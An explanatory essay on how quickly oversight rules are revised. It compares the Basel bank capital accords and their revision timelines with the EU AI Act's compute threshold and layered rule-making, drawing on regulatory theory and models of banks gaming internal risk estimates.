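# How fast oversight rules can be updated when the regulated technology moves quickly: the Basel bank rules and AI

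## What it means to update a rule, in banking and in AI

Governments regulate a technology by writing rules for its makers or users. As the technology changes, a rule may start to miss dangerous products or burden harmless ones. Updating the rule means replacing it with one that fits the current technology. Revision lag is the time between when a rule stops fitting the technology and when its replacement takes effect.

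Banking and artificial intelligence both offer evidence on how long that lag lasts and what shortens it. Bank supervisors from many countries have been revising a shared set of rules, the Basel accords, since 1988. Rules for AI are much newer. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission calls the world's first comprehensive AI law in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, dates from 2024. In both fields, regulators want to limit a danger they cannot observe directly, so they base the rule on a number they can check.

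### Bank capital and risk weights

Most of the money a bank lends comes from depositors and bondholders, whom it must repay in full. The rest is capital, the bank's own funds, which are mainly what shareholders have paid in and the profits the bank has kept. People often speak of banks "setting aside" capital, which Farag, Harland and Nixon, in *Bank capital and liquidity*, consider misleading. Capital is a source of funding that the bank uses like the rest, except that capital absorbs the losses.

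A bank might lend 100, using 96 from depositors and 4 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay 3, the capital shrinks to 1 and the bank can still repay its depositors in full. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the bank owes 96 but has only 95, so it is insolvent.

A bank can cover the losses it expects with the interest it charges, without using its capital. In an example from Farag and colleagues, a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people, expects five of them to default, and covers those losses by charging everyone slightly more than 5% interest. Capital is for losses beyond the expected ones, which are hard to predict. Shareholders also tend to want a higher return than lenders do, which gives banks a reason to hold little capital. Regulators set a minimum level of capital because one bank's failure can spread to others.

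They do not set it as a flat share of everything the bank owns, because some loans are much safer than others. Each asset gets a risk weight, the percentage at which it counts when a bank's required capital is worked out. A loan of 100 at a 50% weight counts as 50. If the requirement is 8%, the bank needs 4 of capital for that loan (100 × 50% × 8%). At a 100% weight it would need 8, and at a zero weight nothing. For the bank as a whole:

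capital ratio = own funds ÷ risk-weighted assets

APRA's *Risk-weighted assets* (2020), an explainer from Australia's bank supervisor, gives the example of a bank with $20 of cash and $10 of government securities, both weighted at zero, $40 of housing loans weighted at 35%, and $30 of business loans weighted at 100%. The housing loans count as $14 and the business loans as $30, so the bank has $100 of assets but $44 of risk-weighted assets.

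Now take a larger bank with $10 of capital and $100 of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 10%. If the risk-weighted assets grow to $120, the ratio drops to 8.3%. The bank can restore it by raising another $2 of capital. It can also reduce its risk-weighted assets by lending less or moving into safer assets. A less welcome way to reduce them is to look for assets whose weights are too low for their real risk. Meeting a rule's measure without reducing the risk that the measure stands for is called gaming.

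The amount of capital a bank needs therefore depends heavily on who sets the weight. Under the standard method, the supervisor does. Larger banks may instead use an internal model, a bank's own statistical estimate of its risk, including, for instance, how likely each borrower is to default. The supervisor has to approve the model, and the bank enters the results into formulas set by the supervisor. If the estimates lower the weight on the loan of 100 from 50% to 25%, the bank needs 2 of capital instead of 4.

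An internal model is one way to update a rule without amending it, because a bank's capital requirement changes when new data on borrowers come in. The worry is that the bank produces the risk estimate and also gains from a low one.

### The Basel Committee

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, based at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland, sets the standards behind these calculations. Its members are 45 central banks and supervisory authorities from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page by the Polish financial supervisor KNF.

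The Basel Committee has no formal authority above that of states under its *Charter*, and its decisions have no legal force, so it cannot give orders to any bank. Its members promise to write the standards into their countries' rules by an agreed date. The standards are minimums, so a country may be stricter.

Under this arrangement, every change takes two rounds of work. In the international round, the Committee decides by consensus, so in practice a determined member has considerable power to block a change. The Committee generally meets three times a year, must consult the public on any draft standard (normally for 90 days, or 45 for a technical amendment), and asks a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision to endorse major decisions. Each jurisdiction then goes through its own rule-making, and until it finishes, a bank there can ignore the new standard without breaking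 any law.

### General-purpose models, training compute and systemic risk

An AI model is the trained core of an AI product such as a chatbot, which adds an interface and other software. The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models. Article 3 defines these as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are examples.

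Developers train a model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of data. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations, which are single calculations on numbers stored to a fixed precision. Regulators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training ends, whereas finding out what a model can do takes testing. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, though compute is only a rough guide to ability.

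*Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model and its testing, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. Systemic risks arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could do large-scale damage, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to evaluate their models, partly by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion.

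According to *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, the basic test for whether a model falls under stricter rules is whether it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act also sets a compute threshold. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations has these capabilities.

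As the best models improve, the phrase "the most advanced" comes to mean something more capable without any redrafting, but the numerical threshold stays at 10²⁵ until somebody changes it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

A compute threshold does roughly the same job as a risk weight, since both use a checkable number as a proxy for danger. If a risk weight is a few points too low, the bank has slightly too little capital. But when a dangerous model falls just below a compute threshold, none of the heavier duties apply to it unless the Commission designates it individually.

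### The layers at which a rule can change

Rule-makers can put the same number in a law, in an annex that officials may amend, or in a guidance note, and their choice largely determines who has to agree before the number can change. The EU's rules for AI have six layers, listed here from the one that should be slowest to change to the one that should be fastest.

| Layer | Who decides | Effect on a company |
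|---|---|---|
| Statute | The Commission proposes; the European Parliament and the Council adopt | Binding |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Binding |
| Technical standard | The Commission requests it; European standards bodies write it | Voluntary, with a legal advantage for those who follow it |
| Code of practice | Independent experts draft it; the AI Office and the AI Board assess it; each company chooses whether to sign | Voluntary |
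| Guidance | The Commission | Not binding, but it shows how the enforcer reads the law |
| Decision about one firm | The Commission for an AI model, the supervisor for a bank | Binding on that firm |

The order follows how many parties have to agree. An update that needs more parties to agree will probably take longer, but a standards committee can still be slower than a parliament.

Changing a statute requires the agreement of both the elected Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. They amended the AI Act this way in July 2026, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Commission can itself amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law through a delegated act, subject to a period for objections, but only where the statute allows it. *Article 97*, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the power to change the 10²⁵ threshold. The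 Commission has no such power over the duties in Article 55, so if those turn out to be the wrong duties, only Parliament and the Council can rewrite them.

Technical standards turn a broad duty into detailed instructions. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation. A company that follows a published harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. The Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated that month. In the meantime, providers of these models can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the Act, but following it does not give them a presumption of compliance.

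The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, reviews the code at least every two years and can propose updates in between. Together with the AI Board, which represents the member states, it assesses whether the code covers the legal duties. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, signatories will be invited to sign the new version and may withdraw at any time. A revised code can therefore be ready quickly but bind only the companies that agree to it. The others must still prove compliance with the Act by other means.

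A regulator can change its guidance without outside consent. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* contain technical criteria for when a model counts as general-purpose, including training compute above 10²³ operations. The Commission can replace that figure by publishing new guidelines, but changing the systemic-risk threshold, which is a hundred times higher at 10²⁵, takes a delegated act. Guidance lacks force, however, and the European Commission (2025) described these guidelines as non-binding when it consulted on them.

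The Commission can classify a single firm's model as having systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Bank supervisors have a wider version of this power, called supervisory discretion, which lets them set additional or different requirements for one bank without changing the general rule. They also exercise this discretion when they approve a bank's internal model.

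Bank rules have similar layers, though countries arrange them differently. In Australia, for example, the supervisor sets the standard risk weights. A Basel standard becomes part of a country's layers only when that country adopts it.

### The three parts of revision lag

Revision lag has three stages. Recognition lasts from the day the rule becomes unfit until the responsible authority accepts this. Decision lasts from then until the authority or legislature adopts a replacement. Application lasts from adoption until the replacement takes effect.

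An invented example shows how these delays add up. A country requires outside safety tests for every AI model trained with more than 100 units of compute, because models above that threshold have a dangerous ability. In January of year 1, a better training method produces the same ability with 50 units. The safety agency notices 12 months later, in January of year 2. Parliament lowers the threshold to 50 units 18 months after that, in July of year 3. Developers get six months to prepare, so the new threshold applies from January of year 4, a lag of 36 months from the arrival of the better training method.

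Suppose the number had been in a document that the agency could amend alone, and that the agency needed two months where parliament needed 18. The total lag would fall from 36 months to 20. This is a real gain, but far smaller than the ninefold gain in the decision itself, because recognition and application would take as long as before.

The problem gets worse if better training methods keep halving the necessary compute every January. When parliament's threshold of 50 takes effect in year 4, a little over 6 units are enough for the dangerous ability, so the new rule is eight times too high on its first day. The agency's version, in force from September of year 2, is two times too high. How much lag is tolerable depends on how fast the regulated technology changes, and a lag that would be harmless in rules for bridges may make rules for AI models useless.

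Recognition is the hardest of the three parts to measure. Adoption and entry into force are recorded in dated documents, but nobody records the day a rule stopped fitting, and people who agree on every other fact may date it years apart. Any figure for recognition is therefore partly a judgement. Basel standards are also harder to time because they go through two rounds of rule-making, first by the Committee and then by national authorities. The simplest convention is to end the decision when the Committee publishes the standard and to count national adoption as part of application.

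Regulators have reasons not to put everything in guidance and single-firm decisions, even though these are the fastest to change. Parliaments are slow partly because they hear objections in public and answer to voters, and a rule that a few officials can rewrite in weeks has a weaker claim to legitimacy. Fast changes also make rules less predictable. Banks make loans that run for decades and AI developers commit money to a model long before release, so both need some idea of the rules that will apply at the end. The effect on lobbying is less clear. A long procedure gives companies more time to weaken a proposal, but a short technical one may draw hardly any attention except from the companies it affects, and a layer that allows quick tightening also allows quick loosening. A government choosing a layer therefore has to consider whether it can change fast enough for the technology it governs,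 and how much legitimacy, predictability and resistance to lobbying the choice would sacrifice.

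## What theory says about when and how to revise a rule

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, which explains why regulators struggle to act at the right time. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, firms and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, since some will turn out to be wrong.

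On that view, an early rule based on poor information is acceptable as long as it can be replaced quickly. Many lawyers doubt that it can. They call the mismatch between fast innovation and slow lawmaking the pacing problem, a phrase associated with the American legal scholar Gary Marchant, who wrote in 2011 about how far the law had fallen behind biotechnology. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) traces much of the slowness in the United States to procedure. Agencies have to produce cost-benefit analyses and environmental assessments, satisfy reviewers in the executive branch and prepare for lawsuits. Their lawyers can cut parts of a draft because a judge might object to them. Many agencies therefore avoid formal rules and issue guidance instead.

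The pacing problem is easy to overstate, because a technology can change greatly without making a rule unfit. A law against fraud covers a false claim whether it is made by letter or through a chatbot. A rule becomes unfit when it depends on a feature of the technology, such as the computation used to train a model, and that feature no longer indicates how dangerous the technology is.

### How often to revise

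The pacing problem combines how often officials revise a rule with how long each revision takes. A small hypothetical calculation separates the two.

Suppose a rule fits perfectly when it takes effect, and the yearly damage from its misfit then grows by c every year. Each revision costs K, which covers the officials' work and the firms' cost of adjusting. If officials revise every T years, revisions cost K/T a year. The misfit climbs steadily from zero to cT before the next revision, so it averages cT/2. Together:

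yearly cost = K/T + cT/2

Waiting longer lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2K/c)

With K = 8 and c = 1, the best interval is four years and the yearly cost is 4. If the technology moves four times as fast, so that c = 4, the best interval is two years and the yearly cost is 8. A fourfold increase in speed therefore justifies revising only twice as often, and the yearly cost doubles even with the best schedule.

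Now suppose that each revision takes L years from first draft to taking effect. The new rule fits the technology as it stood L years earlier, so it starts with a misfit of cL and remains that much worse for as long as it applies. This adds cL to the yearly cost but doesn't change the best interval between revisions. With c = 4 and a three-year procedure, the yearly cost rises from 8 to 20. Revising every year instead of every two would raise it to 22, because the extra revisions would add more to the cost than they removed. Shortening the procedure from three years to one would lower it to 12.

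A badly chosen interval does much less damage. In the fast case, revising every four years instead of every two raises the yearly cost from 8 to 10, excluding the cost of the procedure's delay. A faster procedure can be worthwhile even if it takes more resources. If a more intensive procedure doubled K to 16 but saved a year, it would add about 3.3 to the yearly cost in the fast case and save 4. In the slow case, where c = 1, it would add about 1.7 and save only 1.

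The arithmetic assumes that misfit grows smoothly. If it jumps, for instance because someone finds a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, a fixed calendar works poorly and officials need a way to reopen the rule early. The fast case also requires overlapping revisions. If each revision takes three years and a new one is due every two, work on the next must start a year before the last one applies. An agency with staff for only one revision at a time could not keep that schedule.

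### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawmakers can also try to write a law that needs less revision. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of precise rules with those of broad standards. A "standard" here is a general principle, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, not a technical standard of the kind European committees write. Montana tried such a principle for speeding between 1995 and 1998.

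A precise rule usually takes more work to write than a broad standard, because rule-makers have to work out the answers in advance. A standard takes more work to apply, because the people it covers and the courts have to work out what a word like "reasonable" means in each case. A precise rule is also easier to learn, so people are more likely to follow it.

The comparison between precise rules and broad standards changes when the regulated technology moves quickly. Suppose a precise rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time somebody applies it, while a broad standard costs 20 to write and 5 each time. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 20 uses. If the technology makes the rule's wording obsolete after ten uses, the standard would have cost less.

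The EU's AI Act combines a broad standard, "high-impact capabilities", with a precise rule, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, to determine when its heaviest duties apply. The threshold lets most developers quickly tell whether they are covered. The enforcer and the courts have to decide what the standard means each time the best models improve, so broad wording moves the work of updating to them from the legislature.

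Dickinson would leave most of that work to courts applying general law, such as negligence and fraud, and have legislatures write few new laws for particular technologies. He argues that legislatures cannot foresee how a technology will develop, and that large firms are well placed to shape detailed rules in their own favour. Courts decide real disputes on known facts, so they can extend old principles a little at a time.

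Dickinson's own example suggests that courts can be slow to update a rule too. The US Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hackers, and in 1996 extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. The Act punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access", which could be read to cover an employee who checks private email at work. Lower courts disagreed about the phrase until the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, 25 years after the extension. Dickinson presents the Act as a warning against legislating for a new technology, but it is at least as much a warning about broad wording, because courts can update a phrase only when a suitable case reaches them.

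Relying on courts also means waiting until someone is harmed. That is tolerable when the victim can be compensated, but much less so when the damage exceeds the responsible firm's assets. Minimum capital rules exist partly because a failed bank cannot cover the losses it causes.

### Committing in advance to revise

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that routinely revise their rules. They count a programme as planned adaptation if the government has committed in advance to re-examine the rule from scratch and someone is systematically gathering new evidence in time for the re-examination.

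Few programmes met both criteria. American presidents had been ordering agencies to review old rules since 1978, but only one of these efforts left a public account of its results. McCray and colleagues assembled 32 initiatives from these and other sources and kept five. Six of the rejected initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had carried out the promised reviews. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used a study to adjust a rule.

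Air pollution is the fullest example among the five. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health limits for six common pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme on airborne particles, timed to inform the coming reviews.

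The EPA repeatedly missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after lawsuits and court orders. The reviews nevertheless changed what the agency measured as well as the permitted amount. The early limit covered all suspended particles because policymakers were worried about visible smoke. When researchers found that smaller particles were more strongly linked to illness, the EPA moved to particles under 10 micrometres and later added limits for those under 2.5. A formula that only adjusted the original limit each year would have kept regulating all suspended particles. The missed deadlines mattered, but setting the deadline in law gave outsiders grounds to sue.

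All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners and critics accused the FAA and others of resisting the board's advice.

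Agencies rarely adopt planned adaptation on their own, and in the air-quality, drug and aviation cases the pressure came from outside. McCray and colleagues suggest that officials fear looking weak if they change their minds, find it hard to enforce a rule that may soon disappear, and have little money for revisiting old rules. Firms may prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and campaigners may expect to lose if they have to argue the same case every few years. But McCray and colleagues also point out that nobody has much reason to fund research on a question the government treats as closed. A scheduled review creates demand for evidence. The International Risk Governance Council applied the idea to newer fields at a 2016 conference. Its *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) includes the sessions on autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

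A sunset clause is a stricter commitment because it makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, because lawmakers know little when they first act and will know more when renewal comes up. The drawbacks are that lawmakers have to pass the law repeatedly and that each renewal gives lobbyists another chance to influence it.

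Roberta Romano of Yale applied the idea to financial law in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). Legislatures tend to pass major financial laws after a crisis, when they are under pressure to act and understand its causes poorly. Mistakes are then hard to repeal in the American system because so many people can block a new bill. Romano proposed that such laws come up for renewal after a few years, and that regulators have wide powers to grant exemptions in the meantime.

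*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), by John Coffee of Columbia University, argues against giving laws passed after a crisis an expiry date. In Coffee's view, the scattered public is rarely attentive enough to overcome a well-organised industry except in a crisis. A few years later the public has lost interest but the industry still has its lobbyists, so an expiry date would let the industry end a law by blocking its renewal.

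Romano and Coffee agree that lawmakers act differently in a crisis, but Romano worries more about bad laws staying in force and Coffee about good laws lapsing. Coffee's concern seems more important for bank capital, since a law passed after one crisis with a sunset clause would often expire in the calm years when risk is building towards the next. A sunset clause also forces a decision without making it faster. Drafters could reduce the danger of a lapse by choosing a different default, such as a stricter requirement that takes effect if the legislature fails to act.

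### Letting the firm's own model update the rule

Using a bank's internal model avoids much of this delay, but the bank can game it. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) found in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* that German banks systematically underreported risk. A regulator can still gain by relying on a model that it knows is biased in the bank's favor.

*Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) shows this with a bank that owes $1 and has $1 in cash plus some other assets. The bank can spend the cash on a project that returns either $2 or nothing. It may be in any of four equally likely situations. The regulator cares about the combined gain to shareholders and lenders, but the bank cares only about its shareholders, who can leave lenders with part of the loss if the project fails.

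| Situation | Chance of success | Expected gain overall | Expected gain to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | −$0.80 | −$0.17 |
| B | 40% | −$0.20 | +$0.22 |
| C | 40% | −$0.20 | −$0.08 |
| D | 80% | +$0.60 | +$0.60 |

Shareholders like the project in B but not in C because the bank's other assets are worth more in C, which gives shareholders more to lose.

Without any analysis, the regulator forbids the project because it loses 15 cents on average. The bank can run a rough analysis, which reveals only whether the situation is A, or a detailed one, which identifies the situation exactly. Suppose the regulator inspects everything. If the bank runs the detailed analysis, the regulator allows the project only in D, which is worth 15 cents to shareholders on average. If the bank runs only the rough one, the regulator allows the project in B, C and D, because it pays off on average across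 those three. This is worth 18.5 cents to shareholders, so the bank chooses the rough analysis. The average gain overall is 5 cents.

Now suppose the regulator commits to looking only at the rough analysis. The bank runs both analyses and uses the detailed one to avoid C, where its own shareholders would lose. It still invests in B at the lenders' expense, but the overall gain rises to 10 cents. The regulator does better by letting the bank keep the detailed analysis private, and much better than by ignoring the bank's analysis.

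The advice reverses if the bank owes only 80 cents. Its shareholders then bear more of any loss, so the detailed analysis is worth running even under full inspection, and the overall gain reaches 15 cents. The published version, *Regulating a model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2019), concludes that close monitoring is best when the bank's private gain from producing information is either very high or very low. When the gain is very low, only extreme leniency would make the bank investigate, and the regulator would then learn too little to justify that leniency.

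The argument also applies to capital requirements if "allowing the project" means allowing a bank to hold less capital. Internal models are most attractive where the standard risk weights are crude, as they were in the first Basel accord. Leitner and Yilmaz also apply the argument to drug companies and the side effects of new medicines. It could plausibly extend to AI developers, who might run fewer dangerous-capability tests if regulators saw every result. But the argument depends on the regulator promising in advance not to look too closely and then keeping that promise, which would be hard after an accident.

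Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, studies a different problem, in which a bank knows its risk but reports a more optimistic model to get a lower capital requirement. Colliard calls this a "hidden model" problem and proposes a way to distinguish it from honest error. Strategic errors should grow when demand for loans rises or capital requirements tighten, because understating risk is then more profitable, whereas honest errors should not depend on what the bank stands to gain.

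The natural remedy is to penalise a bank whose losses are implausibly large under the model it reported. The Basel rules have done this for trading risk since 1996, by requiring more capital from banks whose losses exceed their own estimates too often. This is harder to do for loans, because loan models typically forecast losses a year ahead and there is little data to test them against.

Penalties also fail for rare, very large losses, where they matter most. Rival models tend to agree about ordinary losses, because data on those are plentiful, and to differ over the rare ones. A bank with an optimistic model holds little capital, so a loss big enough to expose the model also bankrupts the bank, and the regulator can no longer penalize it. Three other approaches are possible but expensive. The regulator could require enough capital for the bank to survive until its model can be checked,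 reward banks that report high risk, or rescue those banks when they fail while letting the optimistic ones go under.

If penalties are unavailable, Colliard would make the requirement respond less to the bank's report. A bank that halves its reported risk might have its requirement cut by a quarter instead of half. A completely flat requirement would remove the temptation to underreport risk, but it would also ignore what the bank knows about its risk.

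Colliard is more sceptical of the leverage ratio, a minimum level of capital relative to total lending that ignores risk weights. It mainly constrains the safest banks, which then lend less, so interest rates rise, from 8.5% to 10.3% in Colliard's numerical example. Riskier banks can then earn more on each loan, which gives them a stronger reason to understate their risk and lend more. Colliard extends the warning to floors under internal models, a group that includes Basel III's output floor. Jürg Blum argued in 2008 that regulators need a leverage ratio alongside penalties, but Colliard attributes that result to Blum's assumption that there are only two kinds of bank. Colliard derives the interest-rate effect for banks that all lend to the same pool of borrowers, but expects it to hold with separate pools too.

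In the published version, *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (2019), the supervisor can audit models, and needs to audit less when capital requirements are less sensitive to risk. A national supervisor may also want lower capital ratios than an international body has set, and can get them by tolerating biased models, which loosens the rule without amending it.

In Colliard's theory, close scrutiny discourages banks from lying, whereas Leitner and Yilmaz argue that it can discourage them from learning. Europe's move to central supervision of banks offers some evidence for both. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, found that banks under the central supervisor had to hold more capital against loans to the same firm than banks under local supervisors, who had favoured larger institutions. They also found that the banks' risk models became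 less informative.

### Unknown costs and control of the revision

Nobody has established values of K and c for bank capital or for AI. An agency can count the staff time that goes into a revision, but the loss of predictability for firms is harder to measure. The cost of an outdated rule is even harder to estimate, because it includes disasters that have not happened yet and useful products that nobody built. The regulated firms hold much of the relevant data, and they have reason to call a revision expensive if it would tighten the rule and overdue if it would loosen it.

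The calculation also assumes that a revision improves the rule, but it will not if the people in charge want to get rid of the rule. Having different people assess the evidence and change the rule gives some protection, because officials would then have to ignore a public finding. Someone must still decide who appoints the assessors and who can call for a review, and those choices may matter more than the time between reviews.

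## How long each Basel revision took, 1988 to 2026

The Basel Committee has agreed on seven major packages of capital rules since 1988. The fastest took almost three years to go from first public draft to application, the slowest will have taken nearly fifteen, and the median is five.

*History of the Basel Committee*, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), gives most of the dates for the Committee's own work up to 2017. The other dates come from national rules and announcements. Several revisions deal with market risk, the danger that prices move against a bank. This risk arises mainly in the trading book, the assets a bank holds to trade rather than keep.

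| Package | Problem recognised | First proposal | Agreement | Target date | Actual application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | Early 1980s | December 1987 | July 1988 | End of 1992 | End of 1992 |
| Market-risk amendment | 1988 | April 1993 | January 1996 | End of 1997 | End of 1997 |
| Basel II | 1998 | June 1999 | June 2004 | End of 2006, or 2007 for the most advanced models | EU from January 2007; US rule 2008, first full use 2014 |
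| Trading-book fixes | 2007–2008 | January 2009 | July 2009 | End of 2010, later 2011 | EU end of 2011; US January 2013 |
| Basel III | 2008 | December 2009 | December 2010 | In stages, 2013 to 2019 | EU and US from January 2014 |
| Trading-book review | 2009 | May 2012 | January 2016, revised January 2019 | January 2019, later 2022, then 2023 | EU date moved to January 2027 |
| Final Basel III package | By 2013 | Late 2014 | December 2017 | January 2022, later 2023 | EU January 2025; UK date January 2027; US rule not final in early December 2026 |

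The recognition dates are the least certain. The BIS traces Basel I to the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s, when the Committee became worried that the capital ratios of the main international banks were falling. The market-risk date is 1988 because the Committee acknowledged in the first accord that the rules dealt mainly with borrowers who fail to repay and that other risks needed work. The Basel II date is when preparation began, which the BIS puts at almost six years before agreement. Someone who thinks Basel I was already unfit in 1993 would add five years to that lag.

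The later stages are easier to measure. In the next table, the application dates for Basel II and later revisions are the EU's, and the trading-book review ends with the January 2019 text.

| Package | First proposal to agreement | Agreement to application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 7 months | 4 years 5 months | 5 years |
| Market-risk amendment | 2 years 9 months | 1 year 11 months | 4 years 8 months |
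| Basel II | 5 years | 2 years 7 months | 7 years 7 months |
| Trading-book fixes | 6 months | 2 years 5 months | 2 years 11 months |
| Basel III | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years |
| Trading-book review | 6 years 8 months | 8 years | 14 years 8 months |
| Final Basel III package | 3 years | 7 years 1 month | 10 years 1 month |

In five of the seven cases, putting the rules into effect took longer than the Committee's public deliberations. A crisis sped up the deliberations far more than it sped up application. In 2009, the Committee took only six months to agree on the trading-book fixes (informally "Basel 2.5", according to Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank). EU banks didn't have to apply them until the end of 2011, and American banks didn't have to until 2013.

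Revisions have also overlapped. Basel II took effect in the EU in January 2007, and the Committee was amending it two and a half years later. The 2009 amendments were a stopgap pending the trading-book review, but they would stay in force in the EU for about fifteen years.

### Where the years go

Much of the bargaining over a consensus happens before the public sees a draft. Basel I looks quick, at seven months from public draft to final text, because the Committee's members had already been discussing capital for years. In January 1987 the United States and the United Kingdom broke the deadlock by announcing a joint standard. Foreign banks with business in New York and London might have to meet rules that their own governments had not helped to write. This gave Japan and the continental Europeans a reason to settle, and the Committee published its draft eleven months after the announcement.

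The Basel Committee had fewer parties to satisfy when it started with the Group of Ten countries. Its members now come from 28 jurisdictions, including China, India and Brazil. In January 2017, the governors who endorse its decisions postponed the meeting that was meant to complete the final Basel III package because members could not agree on the output floor, a percentage that limits how far internal models can lower a bank's capital requirement. Members took most of another year to agree.

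Impact studies take up more of the time. The Committee sends banks its draft formulas, the banks work out how much capital they would have to hold under the old and new rules, and the Committee adjusts the formulas if the totals look wrong. One study for Basel II, in 2002 and 2003, covered more than 350 banks in over 40 countries.

A study of a rule's effects can also delay the rule after members have agreed on it. After members settled on Basel II in 2004, American supervisors asked 26 banks to estimate its effects. The estimates showed the banks' total minimum capital requirement falling by 15.5%, much more than the supervisors had expected. The supervisors therefore postponed the new rules by a year and added limits on how far a bank's capital could drop.

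Public comment periods took up roughly a year and a half of the five years spent on Basel II. The Committee issued three drafts, in 1999, 2001 and 2003, and spent the rest of the time reading the responses, redrafting, running studies and negotiating. Shortening the comment period to a few weeks would therefore save little time unless the Committee also settled for fewer drafts.

After an international agreement, countries still have to write the rules into national law, and banks need supervisors' approval to use their internal models. The BIS notes that under Basel II, the same international bank needed approvals in several countries. In the United States, banks also had to run the old and new calculations side by side until supervisors were satisfied. The American version of Basel II took effect in April 2008, but supervisors did not let the first eight banks use it to set their actual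 capital requirements until 2014. That was almost ten years after the international agreement on Basel II and more than three years after the agreement on Basel III.

### The final Basel III package, 2017 to 2026

The Committee published the last part of Basel III on 7 December 2017. It rewrote the standard method for loans, replaced the way banks calculate capital for operational failures such as fraud, and added the output floor. According to the BIS, a main aim was to reduce unjustified differences between banks' risk-weighted assets, because many people had lost faith in reported capital ratios during the financial crisis.

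The EU took seven years to apply the December 2017 standard. The European Commission took three years and ten months to propose a law, in October 2021. Parliament and the Council took another two years and eight months, and banks had a little over six months between the law's publication in June 2024 and its application in January 2025. The pandemic accounts for some of this time, because the Committee moved its own target date back by a year in March 2020. The EU did not apply the trading-book rules with the rest and deferred them more than once. Even without the pandemic year, the Commission took almost as long to prepare a bill as the Committee had spent on public deliberations.

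In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, can write most of these rules itself, which is a much shorter procedure than the EU's. It published a draft in November 2022 with a start date of January 2025. It then postponed the start to July 2025, to January 2026 and, in January 2025, to January 2027. It made the last delay to see what the United States would do.

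The PRA's reasoning is sound from its own point of view, because British banks compete with American ones for international business. But if every regulator waits for its largest competitor, the slowest country delays all the others. Australia and Canada didn't wait, and applied most of the package in 2023. Canada then stopped tightening its output floor in 2025, partly because of uncertainty abroad.

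The package has gone through three versions in the United States. In July 2023, three bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), published a proposal that would have raised requirements for the highest-quality capital by an estimated 16% at the affected bank holding companies. Banks campaigned against it, and in 2024 the Fed put forward a softer version with an estimated increase of 9% for the largest banks. Both estimates appear in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

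The agencies then started again. In February 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told a Senate committee that officials had reached a consensus (Bloomberg Government, *Bowman Says US Regulators Reached Consensus on Basel Plan*, 2026). In a March speech, *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* (Bowman, 2026), she said the new proposals would remove overlapping requirements and match the rest to actual risk. The Fed's board considered the proposals on 19 March.

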